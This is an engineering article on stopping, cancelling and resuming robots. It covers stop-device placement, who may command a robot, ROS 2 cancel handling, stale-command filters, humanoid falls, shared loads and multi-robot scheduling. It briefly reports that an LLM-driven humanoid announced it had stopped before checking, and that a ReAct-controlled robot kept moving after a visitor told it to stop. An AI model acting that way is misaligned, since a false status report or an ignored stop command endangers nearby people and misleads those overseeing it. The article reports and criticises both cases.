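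The robot's size makes this worse. The humanoid models that Prather and Keller list average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, while an adult can reach perhaps 70 cm forwards. Anyone close enough to press a button on the robot's body is also close enough for it to fall on them. As an example of how to protect people from falls, Prather and Keller describe a keep-out zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. The button would be in the middle of that zone.

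They conclude that new, accessible ways to trigger an emergency stop from a distance may be necessary. Each of the obvious choices has a weakness:

| Where the stop device is | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's body | Always near the robot, and visitors can find it | People must come within reach of a robot that may hit them or fall |
| On a wall or post | People can press it from a safe distance | The robot may be working far from the nearest one |
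| On a transmitter that staff wear | Moves with the worker | Visitors don't have one, and the radio link can fail |

Designers of a radio stop must also decide what the robot does when the link fails. If it keeps going, the worker's stop button no longer works. If it stops, weak signals will cause unnecessary stops, and any stop is risky for a robot that balances. ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, requires measures to keep people from mistaking an inactive device for an active one. A typical example is a transmitter that has been switched off and left on a shelf but still has its red button.

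A stop button on the robot's body is still worth having, because a person pinned under a fallen robot may be unable to reach anything else. It shouldn't be the only stop device, since a button on the chest is of little use to someone the robot has pushed against a wall from behind.

The respondents also wanted several ways to stop a robot, from cutting the power at once to bringing it to a controlled stop or returning it to a safe state. An operator could learn to choose between them, but a bystander who has never seen the robot before has only a second or two to act. She needs one obvious button, and the designer has to decide beforehand what it does.

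### Stopping, cancelling and resuming as separate rights

One response to worries about misuse is to let everyone stop a robot, but let only the people assigned to a task cancel or resume it. A prankster could then delay a delivery but not redirect it. The standards partly support this, though they have no requirement for cancelling equivalent to the one for stopping. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the new ISO 10218 series requires a safety function for the normal stop, so people can stop the robot without treating every problem as an emergency.

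Suppose a visitor sees a robot stacking boxes in front of a fire exit. She presses stop, but she wants the robot to abandon the job. If she could cancel the job, the robot might carry its current box back past her, or put it down where someone will trip over it. She doesn't know which it would do, and she can't see the other side of the stack. Someone who knows the task should decide whether to cancel it.

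But if the visitor can only stop the robot, an operator who sees "paused" on a screen may resume it with one tap, leaving the boxes to block the exit. A system of separate rights therefore also needs to let her request a cancellation. The robot would stay halted until an assigned person had read the request and accepted or refused it, so nobody could overrule her by accident, even though she would not be in command.

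Letting bystanders stop a robot but not cancel its task has weaknesses. If the stop lasts long enough, glue sets, food cools or a delivery misses its slot, so the bystander has in effect cancelled the task, and the robot has not put anything down safely. A request to the operator can also go unanswered. In a hospital corridor at three in the morning, there may be no operator to read it, and the robot would block the corridor until the day shift arrived. Anyone who runs robots in such places needs either a person on call or a robot that can make a simple, safe retreat when a bystander asks.

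Letting people without training or an assigned role pause a robot but not cancel its task fails when the robot is handling the person who objects. If a robot is lifting a patient out of bed and she asks it to put her down, a pause leaves her hanging in the air while somebody considers her request. Prather and Keller interpret the survey responses as showing that most users want to know about upcoming robot actions or be able to consent to them. A patient who withdraws consent should be able to cancel the lift, even if she has no training or assigned role. The manufacturer must provide a safe way to lower her from every point in the movement.

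Separating the rights to command, stop and cancel a robot is a sensible default in workplaces where an operator can answer within about a minute. In a workshop with one employee, it adds steps but no protection, because the same person holds every right.

### Authority passed between robots

A command can also reach a robot through another robot. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, propose rules for this, known as FSAR. In their example, a robot carrying a parcel comes to a locked door and asks a second robot to open it. FSAR separates four kinds of authority over such a request:

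- **Request**: whether the first robot may ask.
- **Execute**: whether the second robot may carry out the action under its own rules and in its current state.
- **Override**: whether the request may displace what the second robot was going to do. The settings range from never to hard pre-emption, with one for emergencies only.
- **Audit**: whether the system must record the request and what followed.

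A robot's permission to ask another robot for something doesn't oblige the other robot to comply. In the door example, the first robot may ask the second to open the door, and the second may do so, but the request can't displace other work. The system records the exchange.

Authority doesn't pass down a chain by default. If robot A may make requests of B, and B may make requests of C, that doesn't mean A may make requests of C. Each pairing must be permitted separately. A failure doesn't give a robot new authority either, so a robot that drops its load may not commandeer another to pick it up.

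FSAR covers authority between robots and treats human supervision as a separate layer, but its distinctions are useful for people too. The visitor at the fire exit has authority to request a cancellation but not to execute it. If a supervisor allows an operator to restart a robot and the operator asks a passing driver to press the button, the supervisor's permission doesn't extend to the driver, who has not checked the danger zone.

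The proposal also addresses conflicting orders. When the rules neither clearly allow nor forbid a request, FSAR sends it to a human for review. In one demonstration, two robots requested the same carrier at the same time, and the fleet supervisor chose the more urgent delivery. Waiting for a decision is reasonable for parcels that aren't urgent, but two people shouting conflicting orders at a humanoid need an answer sooner, so the robot should stand still while someone decides.

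When a robot loses its authority under FSAR, for instance because a human has overridden it, the change takes effect at the next request and doesn't interrupt an action in progress. This delay would be dangerous if applied to stopping. Carrying a package takes up to five seconds in Qin and colleagues' simulator, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres in that time. Stop commands must therefore bypass the authority scheme and act at once.

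Qin and colleagues tested FSAR in five simulated scenarios with four robots, running each scenario 20 times. They report that it did much better than systems that split each robot into several agents, by 2.91 standard deviations at tracing decisions to whoever made them and by 4.88 at containing failures at the lowest level. But they built the comparison systems themselves, and splitting a robot into four agents in itself makes decisions harder to trace. The simulator left out physical movement and never lost a message. The results show that the rules can work together in software, but not that they make people near the robots safer.

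### Who may do what

The table applies these rules and arguments to one robot in a workplace. Entries marked **R** are based on a standard or law, and those marked **A** are based on argument. The operator is the person who has control of the robot at the time.

| | Start | Redirect | Pause | Emergency stop | Cancel | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (A) | Yes (R) | Yes (A) | Yes, after checking the danger zone (R) |
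| **Second worker** | Not before a handover (R) | Not before a handover (R at a panel, A by voice) | Yes (A) | Yes (R) | By request (A) | Only if assigned and able to see the zone (A) |
| **Remote supervisor** | Only with a view of the area and no local control in use (R for autonomous mobile machines, otherwise A) | Only to a safe position (R for autonomous mobile machines, otherwise A) | Yes (A) | Yes, in addition to devices on site (A) | Yes, if the load and surroundings are visible (A) | Not without a good view of the zone (R) |
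| **Bystander** | No (A) | No (A) | Yes (A) | Yes, from a safe place (A) | By request, or directly if the task acts on their body (A) | No (A) |

The rules cover most of what happens at a control panel, but much less of pausing and cancelling. Every entry for pausing and cancelling, and every entry in the bystander's row, rests on argument rather than a rule. That includes the bystander's "no" under start, because the lockout rule disables other stations but includes no check on who is at the active one.

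The remote supervisor's emergency stop is also marked A. The Machinery Regulation requires a way to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely, but an ordinary stop command sent over a network could meet that requirement. That command may arrive late or not at all, so a site that relies on it instead of a button near the robot has no emergency stop when the network is down.

An employer can change the entries marked A to suit the site. A factory might let a second worker cancel tasks after an hour's training, and a care home might let relatives pause a robot but not send it away. The controls should enforce the employer's choices where possible, because new visitors won't have read the table.

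## What one robot does when its task is cancelled

When an operator cancels a task, the robot may be in the middle of a movement with something in its gripper. Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is carrying a tray of glasses to a dishwasher when the operator calls off the job. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. The robot recognises the command as a cancel. After a pause, it would keep the task and wait to resume it.
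2. It confirms which task the operator means. If it has two jobs in its queue and the operator says "cancel that", it has to ask.
3. It revokes the old task's permission to move, so that nothing already computed for the trip to the dishwasher can reach the motors.
4. It chooses a route to a safe state, such as putting the tray on the nearest clear table.
5. It carries out that route under a new permission, with its protective stops still active.
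6. It reports where the glasses are, what it has left undone, and whether it can start moving again by itself.

Confirming the task can take several seconds, and a robot that keeps driving at 1 metre per second travels another metre for each second it waits. It should therefore stop until it gets an answer, if it can hold its load safely.

The retreat can also fail. If the table is full, the robot should hold the tray still, call someone, and report that the cancellation is incomplete. The emergency stop must work throughout, because a robot clearing up after a cancelled task can still hit someone.

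### How robot software passes on a cancel

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source collection of robot software. It treats a long job as an action, in which one program (the client) sends a goal and another (the server) carries it out and reports progress. An accepted goal is always in one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The server has taken on the goal but not started |
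| Executing | The server is working on the goal |
| Canceling | The server has agreed to cancel and is bringing the work to an end |
| Succeeded | The server has reached the goal |
| Canceled | The server has finished its response to a cancel request |
| Aborted | The server has given up by itself, for example because something blocked the route |

The goal stays active in the "canceling" state, so the robot can put down its load before the task ends. A server can also refuse a cancel request. The task then continues, so the operator's screen has to show the refusal.

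Every goal has its own identifier, so the client can cancel a specific one. A request with a blank identifier and no time stamp cancels all of the server's goals. In ROS 2, programmers decide what the robot does while a goal is "canceling". One programmer may have the robot put the glasses down and another may only set the wheel speed to zero, but both goals end as "canceled".

A job such as loading a truck needs many actions in the right order, and programmers often arrange them in a behaviour tree. The root stands for the whole task, the branches determine what runs next or at the same time, and the leaves start individual actions. Each leaf returns success, failure or "running" back up the tree.

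Kasahara, Akinari and colleagues (2024), in *Development of CPS Platform for Autonomous Construction*, used a behaviour tree and ROS 2 actions to control a backhoe and a crawler dump, a tracked vehicle that carries soil. A cancellation passes through their system as follows:

1. The user clicks a button on the screen.
2. Starting at the root, each node calls the cancel function of the nodes below it, until the call reaches the leaf.
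3. The leaf sends a cancel request, through a ROS 2 action, to the program in charge of the machine's current movement.
4. That program interrupts the movement and runs a cancel routine that a programmer wrote in advance.
5. The result travels back from the leaf to the root, and only then does the tree end the task.

Waiting for the result is useful because if the tree ended the task as soon as it sent the request, the screen could show "cancelled" while the backhoe was still swinging. Kasahara and colleagues tried the mechanism on both machines and report that it worked, but they don't say how many times they tried it or how long the machines took to stop.

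Calling the on-screen button an emergency stop is misleading, because the click has to pass through a user interface, a task scheduler and several messages, and a failure in any of them could block it. Someone whose foot is under the tracks needs a stop that overrides all of this software.

Engineers can test a routine written in advance, but they also have to foresee the situations in which it will run. Halting the backhoe's arm is harmless when the bucket is empty, but if the bucket is full, the same routine may leave a load of soil hanging over whoever comes to see what is wrong.

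### When freezing is the wrong response

The simplest cancel routine is to freeze: the robot stops every joint and holds its position. This is usually right for an arm holding a cardboard box over a table. It is also the right first response when someone's hand is close to the gripper, since any movement could injure them. In a kitchen, however, freezing can leave a danger in place or let it grow.

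| What the robot was doing | If it freezes | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a knife | The blade stays in the air, where someone may walk into it | Lower the blade, keep it pointing away from people and put it down |
| Pouring boiling water | The water keeps flowing | Tip the kettle upright, then put it down |
| Frying food on a lit stove | The oil keeps heating with nobody tending it | Turn off the burner and leave the pan where it is |

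These dangers develop at different speeds. A kettle that pours 50 millilitres a second fills a half-full 300-millilitre mug in three seconds, so the robot has to start tipping the kettle back almost at once. Oil may take minutes to catch fire, which could leave time to call a person.

A designer choosing between freezing and moving has to compare the risk that builds up while the robot holds still with the risk of the movement that would end the danger. Suppose one person a minute walks past a robot holding a knife, each with a one in 1,000 chance of touching the blade, and help arrives after ten minutes. Freezing then carries a risk of about 1%. If putting the knife down injures someone once in 2,000 attempts, its risk is 0.05%, which is 20 times lower. These figures are invented, and the result reverses if someone's hand is beside the blade.

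### Planning a route to a safe state

A programmer can't write a separate routine for everything a kitchen robot might be doing when someone cancels its task. *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (Has, Groza and Pomarlan, 2024) instead treats each cancel command, or "abort", as a new planning problem. When the command arrives, the robot has to find a sequence of actions that takes the kitchen from its current state to one in which every object is safe.

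First, a program records the state of a simulated kitchen at the moment of the abort, including where each object is, what the robot is holding and which devices are on. If the program can't classify an object, it looks the object up in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

Rules then define what counts as safe for each kind of object. For example, perishable food is safe in the fridge, so an apple is safe there even if it is in a bowl. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies all the rules. It can use four actions: put down a held object, move an object, close a storage unit and turn off a device.

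Has and colleagues tested two cases. In the first, the robot was carrying a bowl when the abort arrived, and the plan had one step, putting the bowl on the counter. In the second, the robot had picked up a knife to cut an onion. After 6.552 seconds, the planner produced a two-step plan to put the knife on the counter and move the onion to the fridge.

Both plans are sensible, but the cases were easy. The abort came before the knife reached the onion, so the robot didn't have to pull the blade out. Neither plan included turning off a device, and none of the four actions deals with a pour.

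The planning time also matters, because the robot has to do something safe for those 6.6 seconds. In the kettle example, the mug would overflow before the planner finished. A practical robot could tip the kettle upright with a preset reaction, then use a planner to find somewhere to put it.

In the second case, the onion was already on the counter and the robot hadn't touched it. The planner moved it anyway, because its goal covers every object in the kitchen. Someone who had cancelled the task to cut the onion herself would see the robot take it away. If the goal covered only what the robot had picked up, moved or switched on, the robot would move less after a cancellation and surprise people less often.

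Has and colleagues acknowledge that their planner has no information about whether a shelf is full and treats the counter and the cabinet as equally suitable. It also doesn't represent people, so it can't account for a toddler who might reach a knife on the counter.

### Movements computed before the cancel

A command that the robot began computing before the cancel can still arrive afterwards. Suppose a learned model needs 0.3 seconds to compute the robot's next movements, and the operator cancels 0.1 seconds after it begins. The result arrives 0.2 seconds after the cancel, and if the motor controller accepts it, the robot sets off for the dishwasher again. Engineers call such a command stale. Commands can also become stale while waiting in a queue or crossing a slow network.

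Stopping the model isn't enough, because the command may already be on its way. The check has to come just before the motors. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *NavGPT-3*, describe such a check for a navigation system in which a language model plans the route and an action model steers. Every movement command carries the permission number that was current when the system issued it. Whenever the system revokes or replaces a permission, it raises the current number, n. A filter on the robot accepts a command u only if

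G × [number on u = n] × [preconditions of u hold] = 1

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the operation that issued the command has permission to move. Only one operation can have permission at a time. The preconditions test whether the command still suits the robot's current state.

In the dishwasher example, the trip might run under number 7. Cancelling it raises the number to 8, and the filter then rejects any command marked 7, however late it arrives. The routine for putting down the tray gets number 8 so that the filter will accept its commands. The filter sends a stop command whenever it has no acceptable command, so without the new number the robot would freeze with the tray in the air.

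Zhou and colleagues tested their system on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. In one scenario, they triggered a hazard at an awkward moment, delayed a reply from the model and sent an outdated command again. In another, a soft obstacle entered a protected region while the robot was moving. They ran each scenario 30 times with each version of the system.

| Planning and driving | When a stop takes effect | Trials with a stale command accepted | Missed stops | Time within which 95% of halts were complete |
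|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system without the runtime | Not specified | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 2.15 s |
| In turn | At the next control step | 8 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 1.84 s |
| In turn | At once | 3 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.42 s |
| At the same time | At the next control step | 6 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 1.31 s |
| At the same time | At once | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.18 s |

A robot counted as halted only after its measured speed had stayed below a threshold for a fixed time. A robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel up to 0.18 metres during the shortest halt in the table and up to 2.15 metres during the longest.

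The permission rule as written never accepts a stale command, so the one that got through suggests a fault in how the system applied the rule. Zero missed stops in 30 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of almost one in ten. No version left out only the permission number, so the results don't show how much it contributed. A laser sensor triggered the stops, so the times don't include recognising a person's command.

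### Recognising a spoken stop

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a humanoid listen while it moves. One model interprets speech and camera images, and another plans the robot's actions. They tested the system on a Unitree G1 and gave every command by voice.

The robot halted and recovered a stable stance in nine of ten trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. When someone corrected it during a movement, it responded properly in six of ten trials. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the failures across their tests to the robot's microphone, which doesn't always capture speech accurately, and to the robot's difficulty interrupting one action to begin another.

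In one recorded episode, a user asked the robot to find a person in black and wave to him. The robot had made three forward moves of half a metre when the man said, "Stop approaching me!" The planner continued the approach while the speech model was still interpreting this, and the robot began another move of 0.3 metres towards him 1.46 seconds after he had spoken. After the stop took effect, the robot did not walk any further or wave.

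The system correctly interpreted the man's objection, but the robot was still permitted to follow its old plan in the meantime, so it came closer before the system responded. A small speech recogniser that detects only words such as "stop" could withdraw that permission sooner. The larger model could then determine whether the man wanted to pause or cancel the task.

The robot also said it had stopped without checking whether it had. The speech model produced "I've stopped my task" in the same output that asked the planner to stop. A robot should say it has stopped only after measuring its own speed, as in the Go2 tests.

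Chen and colleagues also compared their system in simulation with ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. In one pair of runs, a simulated visitor told the robot to stop at once and wait. HODAgent cancelled the movement and waited. The robot using ReAct carried on to its destination and only then confirmed that it had stopped. Both runs passed the check on the physical task because both robots eventually arrived, but the ReAct run failed a separate check on the interaction. Only 15 of the 164 simulated cases included an interruption, so the overall success rates are a poor measure of how well either method handles interruptions.

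### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When the G1 stops, it stays standing, which takes continuous control in a humanoid. The lowest layer of software in Chen and colleagues' system updates the targets for 29 joints 50 times a second. Cancelling a task has to end the task but leave this layer running. If the cancellation interrupts a gesture, the software moves the robot back towards a standing pose and checks which way it is facing before it walks again. The controller may carry on after the operator disconnects from the robot, so disconnecting can't replace a halt.

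A walking humanoid can't stop on the spot either. In a simple model that treats it as an upside-down pendulum, it comes to rest if its foot lands at a distance

x = v × √(h ÷ g)

ahead of its centre of mass. Here v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, x is about 0.3 metres. The robot may therefore need another step after the cancel, and a person may be standing where its foot has to go.

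If the power goes off instead, the robot may fall. The IEEE's Humanoid Study Group warns that after a catastrophic failure, a humanoid weighing over 60 kg is likely to tumble or slump and trap anything or anyone underneath, including a toddler or an elderly person. If a 66 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules, as much as a 10 kg box dropped from just over 5 metres.

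This creates a conflict between the Machinery Regulation, which requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, and IEC 60204-1, which requires the stop to end with the motors off. A humanoid could meet both with a category 1 stop, kneeling or sitting in a posture it can hold without power before it switches off. But for the few seconds this takes, it would depend on the motors, sensors and balance software that may have caused the emergency. If a knee had failed, for example, it might not be able to kneel.

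The study group argues that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. Meanwhile, manufacturers are developing their own solutions, but Mint gives only the companies' descriptions of them, without test results. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, said its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance if it detects a problem, such as an unresponsive knee joint, and collapses onto itself if it can't. This might keep the fall within a small area, but it could still hurt someone at the robot's feet. Reger's example was a failed joint, so it is unclear whether the robot would collapse the same way after a complete loss of power.

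Dexmate, a Californian company, builds its robot on a wheeled base instead of legs. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin said that the battery and electronics in the base give the robot a low centre of mass and that it "will not fall". Such a robot doesn't need power to stay upright, so an ordinary emergency stop that cuts power suits it better than a humanoid on legs.

A wheeled robot can tip over if it brakes too hard when its task is cancelled. On a level floor, this happens when its deceleration exceeds g × d ÷ h, where d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass above the floor. If d is 0.3 metres and h is 0.4 metres, the limit is about 7.4 m/s². If lifting a heavy load to a high shelf raises h to 1 metre, the limit falls to about 2.9 m/s². A robot that receives a cancel command while driving with a raised load should therefore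 brake gently and lower the load before it moves on.

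## Cancelling one robot's part in a shared task

A robot whose part in a shared task is cancelled may have put down its load and halted, but other robots may still depend on it. They may share a load with it that they can't hold alone. It may have halted in another robot's path. Another robot may also go on to a step that assumes the cancelled step was done. For example, if the cancelled step was to close a clamp, another arm may let go of a workpiece that the clamp should be holding.

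### The panel as a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which robot actions must finish, or continue, for others to be safe. Suppose robots A and B, each an arm on a wheeled base, carry a 24 kg panel from a rack to a wall frame. Each can hold 15 kg and bears 12 kg of the load. Robot C then drives four bolts through the panel into the frame. Any two of the bolts are enough to hold it.

| Action | What must finish first | What must continue meanwhile |
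|---|---|---|
| A and B lift the panel | Both robots have gripped it | Both grips |
| A and B carry it to the frame | The lift | Both grips |
| C drives the first two bolts | The panel is in position | Both grips |
| A and B let go | Two bolts are tight | The two bolts |
| C drives the last two bolts | Two bolts are tight | The two bolts |

In a drawing of the graph, each entry in the last two columns would be an arrow. If someone cancels an action that another action needs finished, the later action must not start. If someone cancels an action that has to continue, the robot can't simply end it, because something else must take over its job first. For B's grip, this gives a condition. B may let go of the raised panel only if

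n ≥ 2 or R ≥ 24 kg

where n is the number of tight bolts and R is the weight that the remaining robots can hold. With only A left, R is 15 kg, which is 9 kg too little.

Robot planners already use such graphs, mainly to get the order of work right. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that work in connected groups, describes DART-LLM, a planner that uses a language model to split an instruction into subtasks. It records their dependencies in a graph so that independent subtasks can run in parallel. On complex construction tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 45% to 84%. But a graph that records only the order of steps is not enough to cancel one robot's part safely. It would show B's grip as finished once the gripper had closed, and it would not stop B from opening the gripper again.

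Nguyen and colleagues also give a simple test for how closely two robots depend on each other. If one disappears and the other can still complete its own part, they are only coordinating; otherwise they are collaborating. In the panel example, C depends on B while the panel is loose but not after the second bolt is in, so a controller has to apply the test at the moment of the cancel.

### Cancelling robot B at three moments

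**Before the lift**, the rack supports the panel. B opens its gripper and backs away. A must not lift, because lifting alone would raise one end of the panel and could slide it off the rack.

This rule can fail if a cancel arrives between the check and the lift. Suppose A checks B's grip at 10.0 seconds, an operator cancels B's task at 10.1, B lets go at 10.2, and A starts to lift at 10.3 because its check succeeded. Both robots have followed their instructions, but A is lifting the panel alone. To prevent this, one controller should simultaneously give both robots permission to lift. From then on, it should treat any cancel as if the panel were already in the air.

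**In mid-carry**, B has to keep holding. The cancel ends B's part in the plan but starts a joint retreat, in which A and B put the panel somewhere that can support it. B lets go only when both robots' force sensors show that the weight has gone. Suppose the robots move at 0.5 metres per second and are 4 metres from the rack and 6 metres from the frame, with the panel 1 metre above the floor. They have three options:

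- Lowering the panel to the floor at 0.1 metres per second takes 10 seconds.
- Returning to the rack takes 8 seconds, plus perhaps 5 to set the panel down.
- Going on to the frame takes 12 seconds, plus 5 to position the panel and 40 for two bolts, or 57 in all.

Lowering the panel is quickest but leaves it across the aisle. That is still the best choice if B's gripper is overheating. If the operator only wants B for another job, carrying the panel on to the frame may be better, provided nobody has to stand near it while it is raised. A fourth robot could also take B's place. It would need to hold 12 kg if it shared the weight equally with A, or 9 kg if A gripped closer to the middle and took its full 15 kg. The replacement must take its share of the weight before B lets go.

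After C has driven two bolts, B can let go immediately. A can leave too, and C can drive the remaining bolts without them. The controller should check the bolts with a torque reading, since a message that C has finished a bolt doesn't prove the bolt is tight.

With only one bolt in, A and B both still have to hold the panel. C could remove the bolt so that A and B could carry the panel away, but if this took as long as driving a second bolt, they would still be holding a loose panel in the air after 20 seconds. Driving the second bolt is therefore safer, unless B might not be able to hold the panel for 20 seconds.

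Whoever is entitled to cancel B's task should see how long B will go on holding the panel.

### An emergency stop in mid-carry

Suppose someone presses the emergency stop while A and B are carrying the panel. The stop has to end with the motors off, so the robots can't lower the panel or carry it anywhere. Their brakes and grippers have to hold it without power, possibly for an hour.

Robot brakes commonly use springs to clamp the joints and power to release them, so they engage when the power fails. Grippers also need to hold without power, for example with jaws that a spring keeps closed or a screw that the load can't turn backwards. If a suction gripper's electric pump loses power, the gripper loses its hold as air leaks in. A reserve tank delays this, but a panel that may hang for an hour needs a mechanical catch. If B's gripper opened when its power failed, the load on A would exceed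 its limit by 9 kg, and the panel would fall.

The grippers must also withstand the stop itself. If the robots are lowering the panel and brake at a rate a, each one has to support

12 kg × (9.8 + a) ≤ 15 kg × 9.8 m/s²

so a can't exceed 2.45 m/s². If the panel is descending at 0.25 metres per second and the brakes stop it in 0.05 seconds, a is 5 m/s² and each gripper has to provide 178 newtons, about 21% more than its limit of 147. Spreading the stop over slightly more than 0.1 seconds would keep the force within the limit. A controlled category 1 stop could do this, but a category 0 stop depends on how hard the brakes clamp.

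Cancelling is easier at the other two moments. The rack supports the panel before the lift, and the frame supports it once two bolts are in, so the panel stays in place even if every motor loses power.

A gripper that holds a panel without power can also keep a hand trapped. Rescuers who open the gripper manually could drop the panel on themselves, so the instructions should tell them to prop it up first. ISO's 2025 standard for robot installations has separate clauses on holding position (5.2.8) and power loss (5.2.10). The final draft also listed movement without drive power among the subjects the instruction handbook should cover. An annex to the European edition links the old Machinery Directive's requirements on power failure and falling objects to the standard's clause on grippers and other tools.

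### Which robots a stop device should stop

Stopping B alone while both robots are carrying the panel would be dangerous. If A kept moving at 0.5 metres per second, it would pull its end of the panel 10 cm in a fifth of a second, while B's locked gripper held the other end still. The panel could bend, slip or tip a robot over.

The span of control of a control or stop device is the set of machines it acts on. ISO covers span of control in general in clause 5.3.2 and the span of the emergency stop in clause 5.3.3, both under the rules for integrating machines into a robot cell. The final draft also has clauses on stopping associated equipment, simultaneous motion and adjacent cells.

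Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, each device should by default stop the whole machine. A device may stop less than that where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. People must then be able to tell which machines it stops, and stopping them must not create a danger elsewhere.

At a minimum, the Machinery Regulation requires that when machines are designed to work together, their stop controls, including emergency stop devices, can also stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. While A and B are carrying the panel, B's stop button must therefore stop A too. It must also stop C if C could drive a bolt into the moving panel. Once two bolts are in, the panel is no longer a reason to stop C, though a person beside C's bolt driver might be.

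The dependencies change within seconds, but the span of an emergency stop is usually fixed when someone wires or configures the cell. Changing the span with the task would require a safety function that tracks the task reliably enough. It is simpler to make the span cover every dependency that could arise, so that B's button always stops A, B and C. An ordinary cancel can follow the dependency graph more closely, because the emergency stop remains available if the graph is wrong.

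Mobile robots can also cross from one span into another. Suppose a button on the wall of hall 1 stops every robot in that hall. If A is in hall 1 and B has gone through the door to hall 2, the button stops A while B keeps pulling on the panel. Robots that share a load should therefore count as one machine until they put it down, and stopping either should stop both.

### Four ways to respond

The table compares four responses to cancelling B's part in the task. In the last, the robots use compensating actions, which undo the steps already taken or make them safe.

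| Response | Before the lift | In mid-carry | After two bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every robot | Safe | The panel hangs in the air | Safe, but C stops needlessly |
| Stop only dependent robots | A doesn't lift | A and B stop, and the panel hangs in the air | C carries on |
| Finish to the next safe point | The panel is already safe | A and B hold the panel until two bolts are in | B leaves at once |
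| Use compensating actions | B opens its gripper | A and B take the panel back to the rack | C removes the bolts while A and B hold the panel |

Stopping every robot requires no knowledge of the task, so it is a good response to an emergency or when the state of the team is unclear. But it doesn't put the panel down, and it can halt 50 robots because one changed jobs. Stopping only the dependent robots avoids this but relies on a correct graph. If the designer forgot that C needs the panel to stay still, C keeps working. The controller should therefore also stop any robot when it is unclear whether that robot depends on the cancelled one.

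Neither kind of stop settles what happens to a raised load. After halting, A and B still have to go on or go back. The choice between these resembles a problem in database design that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in *Sagas* (1987). A long transaction, such as booking a whole trip, can tie up a database for hours. They proposed splitting it into short steps T₁ to Tₙ, with a compensating step C for each one that may need undoing. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

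T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ or T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either every step finishes, or the system undoes the finished steps in reverse order. For the panel, the steps are grip, lift, carry and bolt, and the compensating steps are unbolt, carry back, lower and let go. The order matters because A and B would strain the first bolt if they tried to carry the panel back before C unbolted it. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow forward recovery from a saved point, which A and B do when they go on to the frame.

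A compensating step doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state. Cancelling a seat reservation frees the seat, but someone may have seen a full flight in the meantime and booked elsewhere. Robots have the same problem, and undoing a movement also takes time and moves a heavy object past people again. A robot can't unglue a joint or fill in a hole it has drilled. If someone cancels robot B's task in mid-carry, the compensating steps still need B. If B is broken, the team can't carry out those steps, and people may have to support the panel.

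A sensible policy is for the robots to move to whichever safe point, earlier or later in the task, exposes people to the least risk, and to freeze only if both routes are blocked or the robots can't be trusted to move. Once two bolts are in, going back would be worse than doing nothing, because C would have to loosen a panel that is already safe.

### When the other robots may keep moving

Even when robots share only floor space, one that halts can upset the others' plans. Cap, Gregoire and Frazzoli (2016), in *Provably Safe and Deadlock-Free Execution of Multi-Robot Plans under Delaying Disturbances*, give a rule for which robots may continue. They assume that a planner has already given every robot a path and a timetable that avoid collisions, but that a robot may then have to halt for a passer-by and fall behind.

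Let xᵢ be the last step of its timetable that robot i has reached. The robot may go on to step xᵢ + 1 only if, for every robot j that is behind it in the timetable,

robot i's place at step xᵢ + 1 doesn't overlap any of robot j's places from step xⱼ to step xᵢ + 1

The rule therefore keeps a robot out of any place that a delayed robot was scheduled to pass through first. Suppose A and B, treated as one robot, are scheduled to carry the panel through a doorway at steps 3 to 6, and C is scheduled to follow at steps 8 to 11. If a person halts A and B at step 2, C can continue to step 7 but must then wait, because its next step would put it in the doorway before A and B have gone through. If A and B halt at step 7 instead, they are already past the doorway and C can continue.

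Cap and colleagues prove that the robots don't collide and that all of them eventually arrive. They rule out collisions by showing that each permitted move keeps the robot ahead clear of every place that a robot behind it must pass through to catch up, including the place where that robot is now. The rule never makes the robot furthest behind in the timetable wait, because no robot is behind it. At least one robot therefore always has permission to move, so the team never gets stuck, and all the robots arrive as long as every forced halt ends.

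These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The robots, modelled as identical discs, must follow their planned paths exactly, so that only their timing can differ from the plan. The plan needs enough margin that being one step late doesn't cause a collision, and the controller must track every robot's progress. Forced halts may last any finite time.

In simulation, Cap and colleagues compared the rule with stopping the whole team whenever one robot halts. They used an empty hall, an office corridor and a warehouse, with 10 to 50 robots. Each second, each robot had a fixed chance q, up to 50%, of having to stand still for that second. For a trip that takes time T without disturbances, stopping all n robots gives an expected time of

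T ÷ (1 − q)ⁿ

compared with a minimum of T ÷ (1 − q) if the robots never had to wait for each other. With q at 10%, stopping everyone makes a trip 2.9 times as long for 10 robots and 194 times as long for 50. A 25-second trip would then take about 81 minutes, against a minimum of 28 seconds. Trips under the new rule stayed close to the minimum in all three settings.

They also tested ORCA, a widely used method in which each robot continually adjusts its speed and direction to avoid its neighbours. Its success rate fell as disturbances became more frequent, and robots often blocked each other, probably because ORCA relies on each robot to do its share of the avoiding, which a halted robot doesn't do.

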